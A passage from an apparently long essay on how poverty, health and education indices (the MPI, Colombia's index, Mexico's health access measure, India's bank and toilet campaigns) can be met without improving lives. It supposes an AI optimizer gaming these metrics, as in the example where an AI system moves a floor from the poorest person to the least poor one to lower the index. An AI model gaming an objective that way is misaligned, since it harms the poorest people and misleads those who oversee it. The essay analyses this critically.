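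The prices in dispute belong to the 2010 formula. Under the current one, the price of a year of life at the margin is

income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20)

which comes to about $150 in the example country, or 7.5% of income. A country with the same life expectancy but an income of only $700 has a price of $34, or 5%. With an income of $70,000 and a life expectancy of 82, the price is about $7,400, or 11%. This range is far less extreme than the one Ravallion found, mainly because none of these countries is as close to the minimum income as Zimbabwe was. The prices are still low where people are poorest, and they change abruptly at the top. Income above $75,000 does not count at all, so in the nine countries that had passed that level in 2023 an optimizer would give up any amount of the excess for the smallest gain in health or schooling.

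### How the MPI counts the poor

The MPI uses household data instead of national averages, so it can show whether the same people lack several things at once. UNDP publishes it with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), using a method that Sabina Alkire, OPHI's director, developed with the economist James Foster. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) uses ten indicators across health, education and living standards, each of which has a third of the weight.

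| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | any member under 70 with nutrition data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | a child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Years of schooling | no member who is old enough has completed six years | 1/6 |
| School attendance | a child who should be in one of the first eight classes is not at school | 1/6 |
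| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Sanitation | its toilet is below standard or shared with other households | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | safe water is missing or at least a 30-minute round trip away | 1/18 |
| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Housing | the floor, walls or roof are inadequate, as with a dirt floor | 1/18 |
| Assets | it owns very few goods such as a radio, telephone or bicycle | 1/18 |

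The Alkire-Foster method turns these answers into an index in four steps:

1. Add up the weights of each household's deprivations. The total is the deprivation score of everyone in the household.
2. Count a person as poor if the score is one-third or more.
3. Calculate the headcount, the share of the population that is poor, and the intensity, the average score among the poor.
4. Multiply the headcount by the intensity.

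Alkire (2019), in *How are people poor?*, illustrates the scoring with Nahato, a three-year-old girl in Uganda. Her family has a solar lamp, so it is not deprived in electricity. But the house has a dirt floor, the cooking fuel fills the air with smoke, and there is no safe water. Some of the family is undernourished, and some of her older siblings are out of school because it costs $2.75 for four months. Her score is one-half. If someone paid the school fees and her siblings went back, her score would fall to exactly one-third and she would still be counted as poor. If the family then got a cement floor as well, she would no longer be counted as poor.

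The household rules create some odd incentives. One member with six years of schooling is enough to remove the schooling deprivation for everyone, so a system that had taught one person in a family of eight would gain nothing on this indicator by teaching the other seven. By contrast, one undernourished member makes the whole household count as deprived in nutrition. The child mortality indicator improves without any intervention once five years have passed since the death.

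In the 2026 update, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered, or 18.9%, were poor by this measure. The number had risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) puts the like-for-like increase at 51.5 million people. Of these, 15.8 million came from updated population estimates in 95 countries that had no new survey. The rest reflects changes in poverty rates, other population changes and differences in which indicators the surveys covered. Part of the rise therefore has little to do with changes in any family's life. The same would be true of part of a fall, so anyone rewarded for a fall would be rewarded partly for something other than improving lives.

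### Why the least poor come first

In a hypothetical population of ten people who live alone, six are not poor, and the other four have deprivation scores of 6, 7, 12 and 15 eighteenths. The poverty cutoff is one-third, or 6 eighteenths. The headcount is 40%, the intensity is 40/72, or 55.6%, and the MPI is 0.4 × 0.556 = 0.222.

A government has enough cement for one floor. If it replaces the dirt floor of the poorest person, that person's score falls from 15 to 14 eighteenths and the index falls by 0.006. If it replaces the floor of the least poor person, the score falls from 6 to 5 eighteenths and the person no longer counts as poor. The method then stops counting the remaining five eighteenths, so the index falls six times as much, by 0.033.

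The least poor person might be undernourished and lack clean fuel, a private toilet and a proper floor. With a new floor, this person would no longer contribute to the index but would be as hungry as before. The poorest person, with a deprivation score of 15/18, could be deprived in every indicator except child mortality.

The next table gives the gain from taking each person out of poverty, assuming for simplicity that each eighteenth costs the same to remove.

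| Starting score (eighteenths) | Eighteenths to remove | Fall in index | Fall per eighteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.008 |

An optimizer with a budget of three eighteenths would therefore take the first two people out of poverty. This would halve the headcount and cut the index by almost a third, to 0.150. Spending the same budget on the poorest person would lower the index by only 0.017 and leave the headcount at 40%.

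Economists had found this pattern in income poverty long before the MPI existed. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, asked how a government should divide a fixed budget among the poor to minimize a given measure of poverty. They proved that minimizing the headcount sends the money to the richest of the poor, so that as many people as possible cross the line. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example with a poverty line of $1,100 and a budget of $1,000. The first $100 goes to a person with $1,000 and the next $300 to a person with $800. The remaining $600 is too little to bring either of the two poorest people up to the line, so the policy maker has no incentive to spend it.

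Other measures lead to other policies. If the government minimizes the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the line, it doesn't matter which poor person gets the money, as long as nobody ends up above the line. If it squares each shortfall before adding them up, money reduces the total most when it goes to the poorest. In the handbook's example, $100 for the person with $800 would then reduce the total five times as much as $100 for the person with $1,000, and $100 for someone even poorer would reduce it more still.

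The MPI combines the headcount with a measure similar to the poverty gap. Among people who stay poor, cutting anyone's deprivation score by one eighteenth lowers the index by the same amount. When someone stops counting as poor, the index falls further because it no longer includes their remaining deprivations, which can total up to five eighteenths. The formula gives no extra weight to the poorest to offset this incentive to help people near the cutoff.

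Bourguignon and Fields also let their government give people money but not take any away, a safeguard that a developer could easily forget. Without it, the government could lower the headcount further by taking from the poorest and giving to those just below the poverty line. The MPI can be lowered in the same way. Suppose the poorest person in the ten-person example has a good roof, walls and floor, so housing is not among that person's 15 eighteenths of deprivation. If an AI system moved the floor to the least poor person's house, the poorest person's score would rise to 16 eighteenths, the least poor person would leave poverty, and the index would fall from 0.222 to 0.194.

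A jump at the poverty line can be justified. In *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, Fields and Bourguignon (1997) distinguish the loss from being poor at all from the loss from being poorer, and defend counting both. They use Adam Smith's example, often quoted by Sen, of a day-labourer in the Europe of his time who would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone who can almost afford the shirt still feels all of the shame, so the last few pennies bring a large gain in capability. When a measure combines such a jump with extra weight on deeper poverty, the best policy may be to spend part of the budget on the poorest and part on those near the line.

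That defence suits some thresholds better than others. A child who can almost afford the school fee is out of school, and paying the difference changes a great deal. The benefit is less clear when a person's score drops from 6 eighteenths to 5, because the one-third cutoff is a convention for deciding whom to call poor, and crossing it brings no particular good in itself. The eighteenth removed may be a cement floor, which would be at least as welcome in the poorest person's house.

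### Answers within the method

Alkire and Foster's method addresses this in several ways, the most basic of which is measuring intensity. If the MPI were only a headcount, a new floor for the poorest person would not change it. Because the index includes intensity, removing any deprivation from any poor person lowers it, as Alkire stresses. Publishing the headcount and the intensity separately also shows how a government lowered the index. When the least poor person leaves poverty in the ten-person example, the headcount falls from 40% to 30%, but the intensity rises from 55.6% to 63.0% because those who remain are worse off on average. A falling headcount with rising intensity suggests that the people easiest to lift out of poverty left it first, though this can happen without anyone being harmed.

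This helps only if the target is the index and not the headcount. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals include a target to at least halve the *proportion* of people living in poverty in all its dimensions by 2030, which a government could meet without helping the poorest half of those people. National poverty targets often take the same form.

Another answer is to report each indicator separately. The MPI is the weighted sum of ten figures, each giving the share of people who are both poor and deprived in one indicator, and Our World in Data's *Share of population living in multidimensional poverty* (2026) recommends looking at how much each indicator contributes to the total. Alkire compares two regions of Chad, Lac and Wadi Fira, where 98% and 99% of people are poor. Lac has more child mortality and undernutrition, while Wadi Fira has a particular shortage of safe water, so they need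 different policies even though their poverty rates are almost the same.

However, these figures leave out people above the cutoff, so they can mislead in the same way as the total. If the least poor person in the example is undernourished, the new floor also lowers the share of people counted as poor and undernourished by ten percentage points, although nobody has eaten more. A count of everyone who is undernourished, poor or not, would stay the same, so anyone checking an optimizer's work should ask for it as well.

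Analysts can also move the cutoff. OPHI tests whether its comparisons hold up under other cutoffs and weights, and it counts people as severely poor if their score is one-half or more. In the 2025 edition, 43.6% of the poor met that standard, according to Vision IAS's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025 Report Released* (2025). With this cutoff, the ten-person index starts at 0.150, and giving the least poor person a new floor does not change it. If the main index fell while the severe one stayed the same, an auditor would know that the help had gone to people who were not severely poor. But a system told to minimize the severe index would look for people scoring exactly one-half.

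Setting the cutoff so low that a single deprivation makes a person poor would remove the large bonus, because every deprivation would count until it was removed. A floor would then be worth 0.006 in anyone's house. But a healthy, educated family with a gas cooker, a car and a shared toilet would count as poor, and few people would accept that definition of poverty. This matters less in an objective for an AI system than in a published statistic, because the objective only has to identify which changes are improvements.

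Destitution measures change the indicators instead of the cutoff. OPHI's version counts a household as deprived in schooling only if no member has completed one year, instead of six, and in sanitation only if it has no toilet. This identifies people in extreme need, whom the ordinary yes-or-no questions don't distinguish from other deprived people. A severely malnourished child and a mildly malnourished one both count as one-sixth in the MPI, so an optimizer would feed whichever child costs less to bring up to the standard. A destitution measure gives it a reason to help the severely malnourished child too, but also adds a second threshold, with a new group of people just below it.

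Bourguignon and Fields's results suggest also squaring the deprivation scores before averaging them. In the ten-person example, replacing the least poor person's floor would then lower the index by 0.011 and replacing the poorest person's would lower it by 0.009, so most of the bias would disappear. If the scores were cubed instead, the poorest person's floor would count almost three times as much as the least poor person's. But the index would no longer split neatly by indicator, because the effect of a dirt floor would depend on what else the household lacked. A government would find it harder to see whether water or nutrition was contributing most to its poverty figure, and it would lose much of the information that distinguished Lac from Wadi Fira. One solution is to give the optimizer the squared version and publish the ordinary MPI alongside it for people to read.

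## Poverty indices as government targets in Colombia, Mexico and India

Several governments have adapted the MPI's counting method to their own priorities and then worked to improve their scores. Colombia's president gave his ministers yearly goals for a national index. Mexico paid its states to enrol people in a health scheme, and its poverty measure counted enrolment as access to care. India ran national campaigns for bank accounts and toilets, and both later became indicators in its index. Surveys and studies in each country give some idea of how much people's lives changed as the numbers did.

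### Colombia's goals and traffic lights

When Juan Manuel Santos became president in 2010, Colombia's planning department was designing a national poverty index and a four-year development plan at the same time. The index has 15 indicators in five equally weighted groups: education, childhood and youth, work, health, and housing. The poverty cutoff is one-third, as in the MPI. According to MPPN, a network that promotes such indices, the plan aimed to cut the share of people in poverty from 30.4% in 2010 to 22.5% in 2014. It also set a goal for every indicator.

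The planners derived these goals from a simulation. They asked each ministry what it intended to build or pay for over the four years, then edited the records of a household survey as if the ministries had done all of it. If the housing ministry had promised 70,000 homes for people in extreme poverty, they treated 70,000 substandard homes as replaced. They selected households by each programme's eligibility rules, and chose at random when there were too few homes for everyone eligible. They then recalculated the index from the edited survey to get a goal for each year.

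The monitoring system took up an unusual amount of ministers' time. *National Roundtable and Dashboard for Poverty Reduction in Colombia* (Zavaleta and Angulo, 2017) describes a roundtable that Santos chaired at least twice a year and that ministers had to attend in person. A dashboard gave each indicator a colored light: red for less than 10% of the way to the quarterly or yearly goal, yellow for 10% to 25%, and green for anything above that. These thresholds were generous, since a ministry that had to lower a rate from 20% to 16% would get a green light once the rate fell below 19%.

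The index came from a yearly household survey. For meetings between surveys, the planners estimated progress from administrative data, such as the health ministry's monthly count of people newly enrolled in public insurance. A ministry could therefore improve its quarterly rating by enrolling people, whether or not they could see a doctor. But each March the roundtable reviewed the new survey results and Santos then explained them at a press conference, so a ministry with inflated records risked embarrassment within a year.

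The best argument for the system comes from a dispute over housing. The government had promised a million homes, 420,000 of them for people in extreme poverty, and the housing minister proposed large projects in the big cities. Officials compared the sites with the poverty maps and found that most extremely poor households were in the countryside. The housing, planning and finance ministries argued about it, and the government changed its programmes, including one that gave homes away. Unlike a target for the number of homes built, the index exposed the mistake, because it counted only homes that reached deprived households. This account comes from Roberto Angulo, who helped to design the index and so is not a neutral source, but it is a specific case of a target improving a policy.

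### What changed in Colombia

The official poverty rate for 2014 was 21.9%, slightly better than the target. It continued to fall under later governments, reaching 9.9% in 2025, according to *Pobreza multidimensional en Colombia* (2026) from DANE, the national statistics office. In the recalculated series that DANE now uses, the 2010 rate was 29.7% (Colombia Reports, *Multidimensional poverty in Colombia drops 1.6 points to 9.9%*, 2026), so the rate has fallen by two-thirds since 2010.

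The individual indicators changed by very different amounts. In the table below, the figures up to 2012 and the goals come from the roundtable's dashboard, and the 2025 figures come from DANE's *Pobreza Multidimensional 2025* (2026). The recalculation may explain small differences between the two sources.

| Share deprived (%) | 2008 | 2012 | Goal for 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has no health insurance | 24.2 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
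| Someone was ill and did not get care | 8.9 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Adults average under nine years of schooling | 58.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| Someone works without a pension | 80.6 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 70.0 |
| Someone is unemployed for over a year | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 13.1 |
| Dirt floor | 7.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Insurance had by far the most ambitious goal, and Colombia has still not reached it. The country met its overall target anyway because other indicators improved more than planned. MPPN regards this as an advantage, since a delay in one ministry need not make the whole plan fail. But a country can also meet the target this way while the people who needed insurance still lack it, and Nussbaum rejects this kind of offsetting.

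In a World Bank note, Balcázar, Malásquez and colleagues identify health insurance, schooling and children's progress through school as the main causes of the fall between 2010 and 2016. Of these, insurance coverage could most easily have risen without improving access to care. The index includes a check on this, an indicator of whether anyone who had a health problem in the past 30 days went without professional care. The share who did fell by more than two-thirds between 2008 and 2025. Insurance may not have caused all of that decline, but both changes together suggest that much of the new coverage was real.

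In the latest year, though, the two indicators moved in opposite directions in some places. In rural areas, the share of households with an uninsured member fell from 4.4% to 3.8%, while the share where someone went without care rose from 2.8% to 3.4%. In the eastern region, the first figure fell from 6.4% to 5.4% and the second rose from 1.7% to 2.6%. DANE classes all four changes as statistically significant. They are small, and a single year may be misleading, but a government that watched only insurance would have missed the increases in households going without care.

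Income data also support the view that Colombians became better off. Income poverty on the dashboard fell from 40.2% in 2009 to 32.7% in 2012. DANE's *En 2025, en el total nacional, la pobreza monetaria fue del 28,0%* (2026), which uses a different household survey from the one behind the index, reported a fall from 31.8% to 28.0% in a single year. The decline in the index is therefore not just a result of the questions used to calculate it.

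Since 2010 the poverty rate has fallen by 16.6 points in towns, to 6.3%, and by 28.4 points in the countryside, to 22.4%. The rural rate fell more in points but less in proportion, so it went from 2.2 times the urban rate to 3.6 times.

The average deprivation score of people who are still poor has stayed close to 40% since 2022, only about seven points above the cutoff. DANE's breakdown of the index implies that 99% of them live with someone who works without a pension and 95% live in a household with little schooling. Together, these two deprivations add 20 points to a household's score, and neither is quick to fix. Lacking health insurance adds 10 points, and insurance is much quicker to provide. About one poor person in five lives in a household where someone lacks it, and for many of them, providing it would be enough to bring the household below the cutoff. An optimizer would start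 with those households, which would no longer count as poor even though their jobs and schooling had not changed.

### Indicators that wear out

By 2016, five of the 15 indicators no longer captured much deprivation at the national level, according to Balcázar and colleagues. Only 4.5% of households had inadequate floors, 4% faced barriers to health care, 2.9% had a child out of school, 2.6% had a child at work and 1.9% had inadequate walls. These low rates are mostly good news, but they make the index a weaker guide to policy. The government can do little more to improve walls, for example, and the index may not include whatever now holds poor Colombians back. The government was already revising the indicators when Balcázar and colleagues published their note.

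Dropping an indicator because its national average is low would be a mistake if the deprivation is still common in rural areas. In the countryside, 16.3% of households still had inadequate floors, and 37% lacked safe drinking water, compared with less than 10% nationally.

Balcázar and colleagues also found that the index can fall without any social progress. Colombia counts a household as deprived if a child between 7 and 17 is behind at school. A 17-year-old with only nine years of education makes the household deprived, but stops counting on turning 18. A household without children can't be deprived in any of the childhood indicators, which carry a fifth of the weight, so the measured rate goes down as birth rates fall and the population ages. A government or AI system rewarded for reducing the index could therefore be rewarded even if it did nothing.

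Colombia has a committee that validates its poverty estimates to guard against implausible results and political pressure. In *From Multidimensional Poverty Measurement to Multisector Public Policy for Poverty Reduction*, Angulo (2016) explains that the government created it after a dispute over income poverty data had damaged public trust. Four experts and two government members vote on its decisions.

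The committee recently questioned the country's biggest improvement, in the remote eastern department of Vichada, where measured poverty fell from 70.2% to 55.2% in 2025. In the department's rural areas, the share of households with someone who could not read or write fell by 28.7 percentage points in a year, more than any literacy campaign could plausibly achieve. In a joint statement, DANE (2026) and the committee said they could find nothing to explain a fall of that size and advised caution. They also noted the difficulty of interviewing people across language barriers and of checking answers once the survey teams had left. Nobody accused anyone of cheating. An index used as a target needs this kind of review because officials who benefit from an error have little reason to look for it.

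Zavaleta and Angulo considered the roundtable's dependence on the president's interest its main weakness. Iván Duque, president from 2018 to 2022, revived it in another form and always chaired it himself. MPPN's *Reducing multidimensional poverty must be a priority for global leaders* (2025) reports that his version tracked 500 indicators with the same three colors. A set that large is harder to game than a single index, but it is also too large for a cabinet to discuss.

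### Access to health care in Mexico

Mexico counts a person as poor if they have an income below the poverty line and at least one of six social deprivations, one of which is lack of access to health services. *Análisis de los resultados de la medición de la pobreza multidimensional, 2024* (2025), by the national statistics institute INEGI, defines access as being enrolled with, or entitled to care from, a public institution or private service, so an enrolled person counts as having access even if their clinic has no doctor.

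Mexico's Seguro Popular, a public insurance scheme launched in 2004 for people without a formal job, covered a set package of treatments. The federal government paid the states according to how many people they had enrolled, which gave them a strong reason to sign people up. The share of Mexicans counted as lacking access to health care fell from 38.4% in 2008 to 15.6% in 2016.

Evidence on care received was more mixed. King, Gakidou and colleagues (2009), in *Public policy for the poor?*, ran a randomized trial in which some areas got the scheme earlier than others. After ten months, fewer families in those areas faced ruinous medical bills, a real gain in security, but the trial found no increase in the use of health services and no improvement in health. Ten months is short for a health reform, so benefits may have come later, but the result shows that enrolment can rise a long way before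 people get more care.

The government of Andrés Manuel López Obrador replaced Seguro Popular in 2020 with a new institute, INSABI, which was meant to treat anyone without social security, without requiring them to enrol. INSABI closed in 2023, and the IMSS-Bienestar programme took over. The next table combines the health figures from SNIEG, Mexico's national statistical system, with poverty figures from a presentation by CEIGEP (2025), a statistics committee in the state of Puebla.

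| Year | No access to health services (%) | Three or more deprivations (%) | In poverty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| 2018 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 41.9 |
| 2020 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 43.9 |
| 2022 | 39.1 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| 2024 | 34.2 | 20.8 | 29.6 |

The measured share of people without access rose sharply, especially in the countryside, where it went from 13.7% in 2018 to 54.8% in 2022. But it is hard to tell how much care people lost. A farmer who had a Seguro Popular card in 2018 and used the village clinic was officially counted as having access. If she went to the same clinic in 2022 but told the interviewer that she did not belong to any scheme, she was counted as lacking access, even though the law may have entitled her to the same treatment in both years.

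Other evidence suggests that part of the loss was real. Household spending on health rose by about 40% between 2018 and 2020 in INEGI's survey, which is consistent with people turning to private doctors, though the pandemic must explain some of the rise. In an evaluation, Coneval, the council then responsible for measuring poverty, criticized the split between institutions of different quality, which gave people without social security worse care. The official rate probably exaggerates a real decline in access to care, just as its earlier fall probably exaggerated the improvement.

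The recent recovery raises the same problem. INEGI changed the survey's questions in 2020, when Seguro Popular disappeared, and again in 2024, when it added answers for public health centres and hospitals and for private medical insurance. Some of the 4.9-point fall between 2022 and 2024 could come from people recognizing their situation in the new answers. Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia's *El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI para mantener una medición* (2025), a statement from a group of think tanks, praised INEGI's technical work but said the comparability of the health and water indicators still needed attention. The questions have to change when a scheme does, so this can happen without bad faith, but the changes can shift the result as much as building hospitals would.

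Poverty fell sharply during the same years, mostly because incomes rose. The share of people below the income line fell from 49.9% in 2018 to 35.4% in 2024, according to figures quoted by Vocero (2025). A person counts as poor only if they have both an income below the line and at least one social deprivation, so someone whose pay rises above the line leaves poverty even after losing health care. The group with enough income but at least one social deprivation grew from 26.4% to 32.2% of the population. Between 2018 and 2022, the poverty rate fell by 5.6 percentage points while the share of people with three or more deprivations rose by 4.7 points. A president judged on the poverty rate alone would have had little reason to repair the health system.

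### The end of CONEVAL

Since the 2000s, Mexico had divided poverty measurement between two bodies. INEGI ran the household survey, and CONEVAL, a council founded in 2004, defined poverty, calculated the rate and evaluated social programmes. In November 2024 Congress passed a reform that abolished CONEVAL and several other autonomous bodies. In June 2025 the lower house voted 348 to 132 to transfer CONEVAL's work to INEGI (Cámara de Diputados, 2025). INEGI took over on 17 July (LatinNews, *In brief*, 2025) and published its first poverty figures less than a month later.

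Supporters of the change argued that it removed duplication. According to Vocero's summary of the proposal, CONEVAL's work had been valuable but overlapped with INEGI's. Deputies who backed the transfer also said it would preserve INEGI's autonomy and the quality of its technical work, according to a summary from the Cámara de Diputados (2025). INEGI has a good reputation and does not answer to the ministries whose results it measures. It promised to keep CONEVAL's method and used it for the 2024 figures.

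Lorena Piñón, an opposition deputy, objected that counting a population and measuring multidimensional poverty are different sciences (Rojas, 2025). In July, a consortium of think tanks called CONEVAL's end a significant loss for the country, citing its experience in evaluating social policy and measuring poverty (Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia, 2025). CONEVAL itself had urged the state in February to keep producing evidence on both (Coneval, 2025).

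The critics have a good point about the loss of checks, but there is little evidence of harm so far, and nobody has shown that INEGI adjusted its figures to please the government. INEGI now writes the survey questions, decides how to count the answers and announces the poverty rate. Previously, a second institution had the staff and the standing to object when a change in the questions changed the result. It also evaluated the programmes behind the numbers, which requires more than an enrolment rate. INEGI now has that task too, and will need to criticize ministries in public to do it well.

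INEGI has at least continued to publish more than the headline poverty rate. In March 2026, it updated a set of indicators of effective access to social rights, meant to complement the poverty measure (INEGI, 2026). For health, effective access is closer to capability than enrolment is, because it depends on whether a person can actually reach and afford a service.

### Bank accounts and toilets in India

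India's national index dates from 2021. The government think tank NITI Aayog designed it by adding maternal health and bank accounts to the ten indicators of the global MPI, which include sanitation. A household is deprived in banking if no member has a bank or post office account. By 2021, the government had spent years trying to increase the number of accounts and toilets.

The banking campaign, Jan Dhan, began in August 2014 and opened more than 200 million accounts in two years. Critics pointed out that most were empty at first. The share of empty accounts then fell from 76% in September 2014 to 24% in August 2016. In September 2016 *The Indian Express* reported that one reason was one-rupee deposits. Banks' replies to its information requests showed about 10.5 million accounts containing exactly one rupee. Staff said they were under pressure to reduce the number of empty accounts, and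 some had made the deposits themselves, with their own money or branch funds.

The one-rupee accounts were only about 4% of the total, so they explain a small part of the fall. They falsified the evidence that people were using their accounts, but had no effect on the poverty index, which counts an account whatever its balance. The World Bank's Global Findex survey is a better guide to use. It found that the share of Indian adults with an account rose from 53% in 2014 to 80% in 2017, which confirms the campaign's main claim. It also found that about half of the accounts had been inactive for a year.

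An unused account can still be a capability. During the pandemic lockdown in spring 2020, the Indian government sent 500 rupees a month for three months to women with Jan Dhan accounts, and roughly 200 million women could receive the money because they already had accounts. Staff who deposited a rupee to make an account look used were improving a measure of functioning that barely reflected a woman's option to use her account when she needed it. That option depended more on whether she could reach a bank and controlled her own account.

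The sanitation campaign, Swachh Bharat, aimed to end open defecation by October 2019. Officials built more than 100 million toilets in rural areas, and the government declared success on schedule. In *Revisiting Open Defecation*, Gupta, Khalid and colleagues (2020) report on interviews with rural families in four northern states in 2014 and 2018. Between those years, the share of households with a latrine rose from 37% to 71%, and the share of people who defecated in the open fell from about 70% to 44%.

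This is a large improvement in a short time, and it suggests that the toilets were not only for show. But almost a quarter of people with a latrine at home still went outside, the same proportion as in 2014, so the campaign had increased latrine ownership without changing how owners behaved. The government's own national sanitation survey of 2018–19 found that over 96% of people with access to a toilet used it. Differences in coverage and question wording may explain part of the gap. People may also have been less willing to admit to open defecation when the interviewer seemed to come from the campaign.

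Some toilet owners presumably had a choice and preferred the fields, so toilet use is an imperfect measure of freedom here. Sanitation is a harder case than fasting because one family's choice can make the neighbours' children ill. The coercion officials used to meet the target was a clearer loss of freedom. More than half of the people interviewed in 2018 knew of coercion in their village, such as fines or threats to withhold government benefits. An indicator based on toilets does not distinguish a household that built one under threat of losing its food ration from a household that had wanted one for years.

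India's national index fell from about 25% in 2015–16 to 15% in 2019–21. The index uses a large health survey that the sanitation officials did not run, which makes the fall more credible than the campaign's own records. In the same period, deprivation in sanitation fell by about 22 points and deprivation in nutrition by only about six. This may be partly because building toilets is easier to order and count than feeding children properly. Mahapatra, in *238 million Indians are multidimensionally poor*, reports that the October 2026 update of the global MPI found good progress on basic amenities, but that almost a fifth of the world's multidimensionally poor people still live in India.

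### Software that plans budgets around indicators

In all three countries, people chose the policies. The nearest existing case of software optimizing such targets is a group of planning models that estimate how a budget would affect development indicators. Colombia's simulation was a simple version that calculated a poverty rate from spending plans. MPPN points out that planners could also run it backwards, starting with the rate they wanted and estimating the cost.

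Policy Priority Inference is more sophisticated. Omar Guerrero and Gonzalo Castañeda (2020) introduced it in a paper of that name, and the UN Development Programme has supported its use in Mexico. The model simulates a government that wants to bring a set of indicators up to their targets, and repeats the following steps many times:

1. The government divides its budget among the indicators, taking account of how far each is from its target.
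2. An official in charge of each indicator spends some of the money on the policy and may divert the rest.
3. The indicator may then improve. Effective spending makes this more likely, and progress on related indicators can help or hinder it.
4. Officials learn from whether diverting money paid off or led to a penalty, and the government revises its budget.

Researchers fit the model to a country's past data and can then test different budgets to see which targets are out of reach by 2030, or whether extra money for one indicator would hold back another. This is useful because budgets and indicators do not have a simple relationship. More money for schools, for example, may achieve little if officials waste it or if pupils are too ill to attend.

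Policy Priority Inference is also more realistic than Colombia's simulation, which, as Zavaleta and Angulo note, left out indirect effects and the responses of households. It was built to explain and compare budgets, and an elected government still decides whether to follow its results, which limits the damage from any gap between the indicators and people's freedom. The gap would matter much more if a government let an AI system search the model for the best budget and put it into effect, because a higher indicator counts as development in the model. The simulation includes officials who steal money from a health programme, but not officials who spend it on raising the indicator without improving care, for example by handing out cards for clinics that have no doctors.

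## Education and health: more service, no more freedom

Handing out insurance cards for a clinic with no doctors raises the insurance coverage rate without anyone falsifying a record. School attendance and hospital births can also increase without benefiting the people counted. A girl may attend class for six years and still be unable to read, and a woman may give birth in a hospital that is no safer than her home. Auditing the registers would not reveal these failures, so evaluators need other evidence of whether the service helped the person who received it.

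### Every child in primary school

In 2000, United Nations members agreed on what became the eight Millennium Development Goals for 2015. One was for every child to complete primary school. Brookings' *Equitable Learning Is the True Intent of the Education MDGs* lists the schooling indicators countries reported: the number of children in primary school, the share of first-graders who finished it, youth literacy, and the ratio of girls to boys. Only literacy has much to do with learning, and many countries measured it by asking people whether they could read.

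Enrolment in developing regions rose from 83% in 2000 to 89% in 2008, and the UN's final figure for 2015 was 91%. Learning lagged far behind. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, estimated in 2014 that 250 million of the world's 650 million children of primary-school age were not learning basic reading and mathematics, including about 130 million who were in school.

The gap between enrollment and reading ability is easy to see in rural India because volunteers for the ASER survey visit homes every year or two and test children's reading. More than 96% of rural children aged 6 to 14 were enrolled in both 2010 and 2014. Over that period, the share of fifth-graders who could read a second-grade text fell from about 54% to 48%. Part of the fall may come from a 2010 law that stopped schools from holding pupils back, so that weak readers reached fifth grade sooner. The law would also have increased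 years of schooling.

However, average reading scores can fall when enrolment expands, even if more children learn to read, because the new pupils tend to come from poorer families. If 80 out of 100 children go to school and half of them learn to read, there are 40 readers. If 95 go and only 45% learn, there are about 43. Anyone judging the enrolment drive by test scores alone would count this as a failure.

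*The Education Millenium Development Goal Beyond 2015* describes one solution, a Millennium Learning Goal proposed by the World Bank economists Deon Filmer, Amer Hasan and Lant Pritchett. It would set a standard for what all children of a certain age can do, in school or not, so that new pupils no longer lower the result. Van der Gaag and Adams (2010), in *Where is the Learning?*, also wanted the international debate to move from enrolment alone to enrolment plus learning. The UN went some way towards this with its next set of goals, the Sustainable Development Goals, whose indicators include the share of children who reach minimum proficiency.

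Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, a former director of the UN office behind the Human Development Report, thinks the Millennium Goals had problems beyond overlooking learning. She and the human rights scholar Alicia Ely Yamin led a project that examined 11 of the goals and targets. In *Lessons for Setting Targets and Selecting Indicators* (2015), they conclude that a global goal can attract support and money to a neglected problem, but can also distort policy and how people understand the problem. They blame the distortion partly on quantification itself and partly on the choice of indicators.

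In 2000, governments meeting in Dakar agreed on six education goals, which included early childhood care, adult literacy and teaching quality. The Millennium Goals kept only primary completion and equal numbers of girls and boys in school. Unterhalter (2014), in *Measuring Education for the Millennium Development Goals*, argues that this narrow selection had "perverse consequences" because it left out quality, context and equity, and that it limited what schools could contribute to the other goals. Adult literacy classes, which competed with primary schools for teachers and money, were now an omitted attribute of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

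Fukuda-Parr also objects to setting the same goals for every country. In a 2013 talk summarized in the Bahá’í International Community's *Sakiko Fukuda-Parr reflects on the impacts of global goal setting*, she said this had pushed national priorities aside and undermined domestic campaigners. A country with nearly full primary enrolment might have most needed better secondary schools, but it would have earned no credit for improving them. Without the goals, however, governments might have enrolled fewer children and taught them no better.

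### Years of schooling adjusted for learning

The World Bank's Human Capital Index tries to count schooling and learning together, using a measure called learning-adjusted years of schooling:

learning-adjusted years = expected years of schooling × (average test score / 625)

The Bank converts different test scores to one scale, on which 625 stands for advanced attainment. In the 2020 edition, a child in India could expect 11.1 years of school by the age of 18, and Indian pupils scored 399 on average. The adjusted figure is 11.1 × 399/625, or 7.1 years, which is four years fewer.

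This adjustment changes what an optimizer would do. In the HDI, an extra year of enrolment counts in full even if pupils learn nothing. With the adjustment, it adds at most 0.64 adjusted years, and less if the new pupils lower the average score. Raising the average score by 36 points adds as much. A government could still raise scores by drilling pupils for the test or keeping weak pupils at home on test day, but it would find it much harder to improve its result by adding lessons that teach nothing.

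Everything then depends on the test score, which is evidence of learning only if the pupil earned it. That used to be in doubt mainly when pupils cheated, but AI tutors have put it in doubt for ordinary schoolwork.

### An exam without the AI tutor

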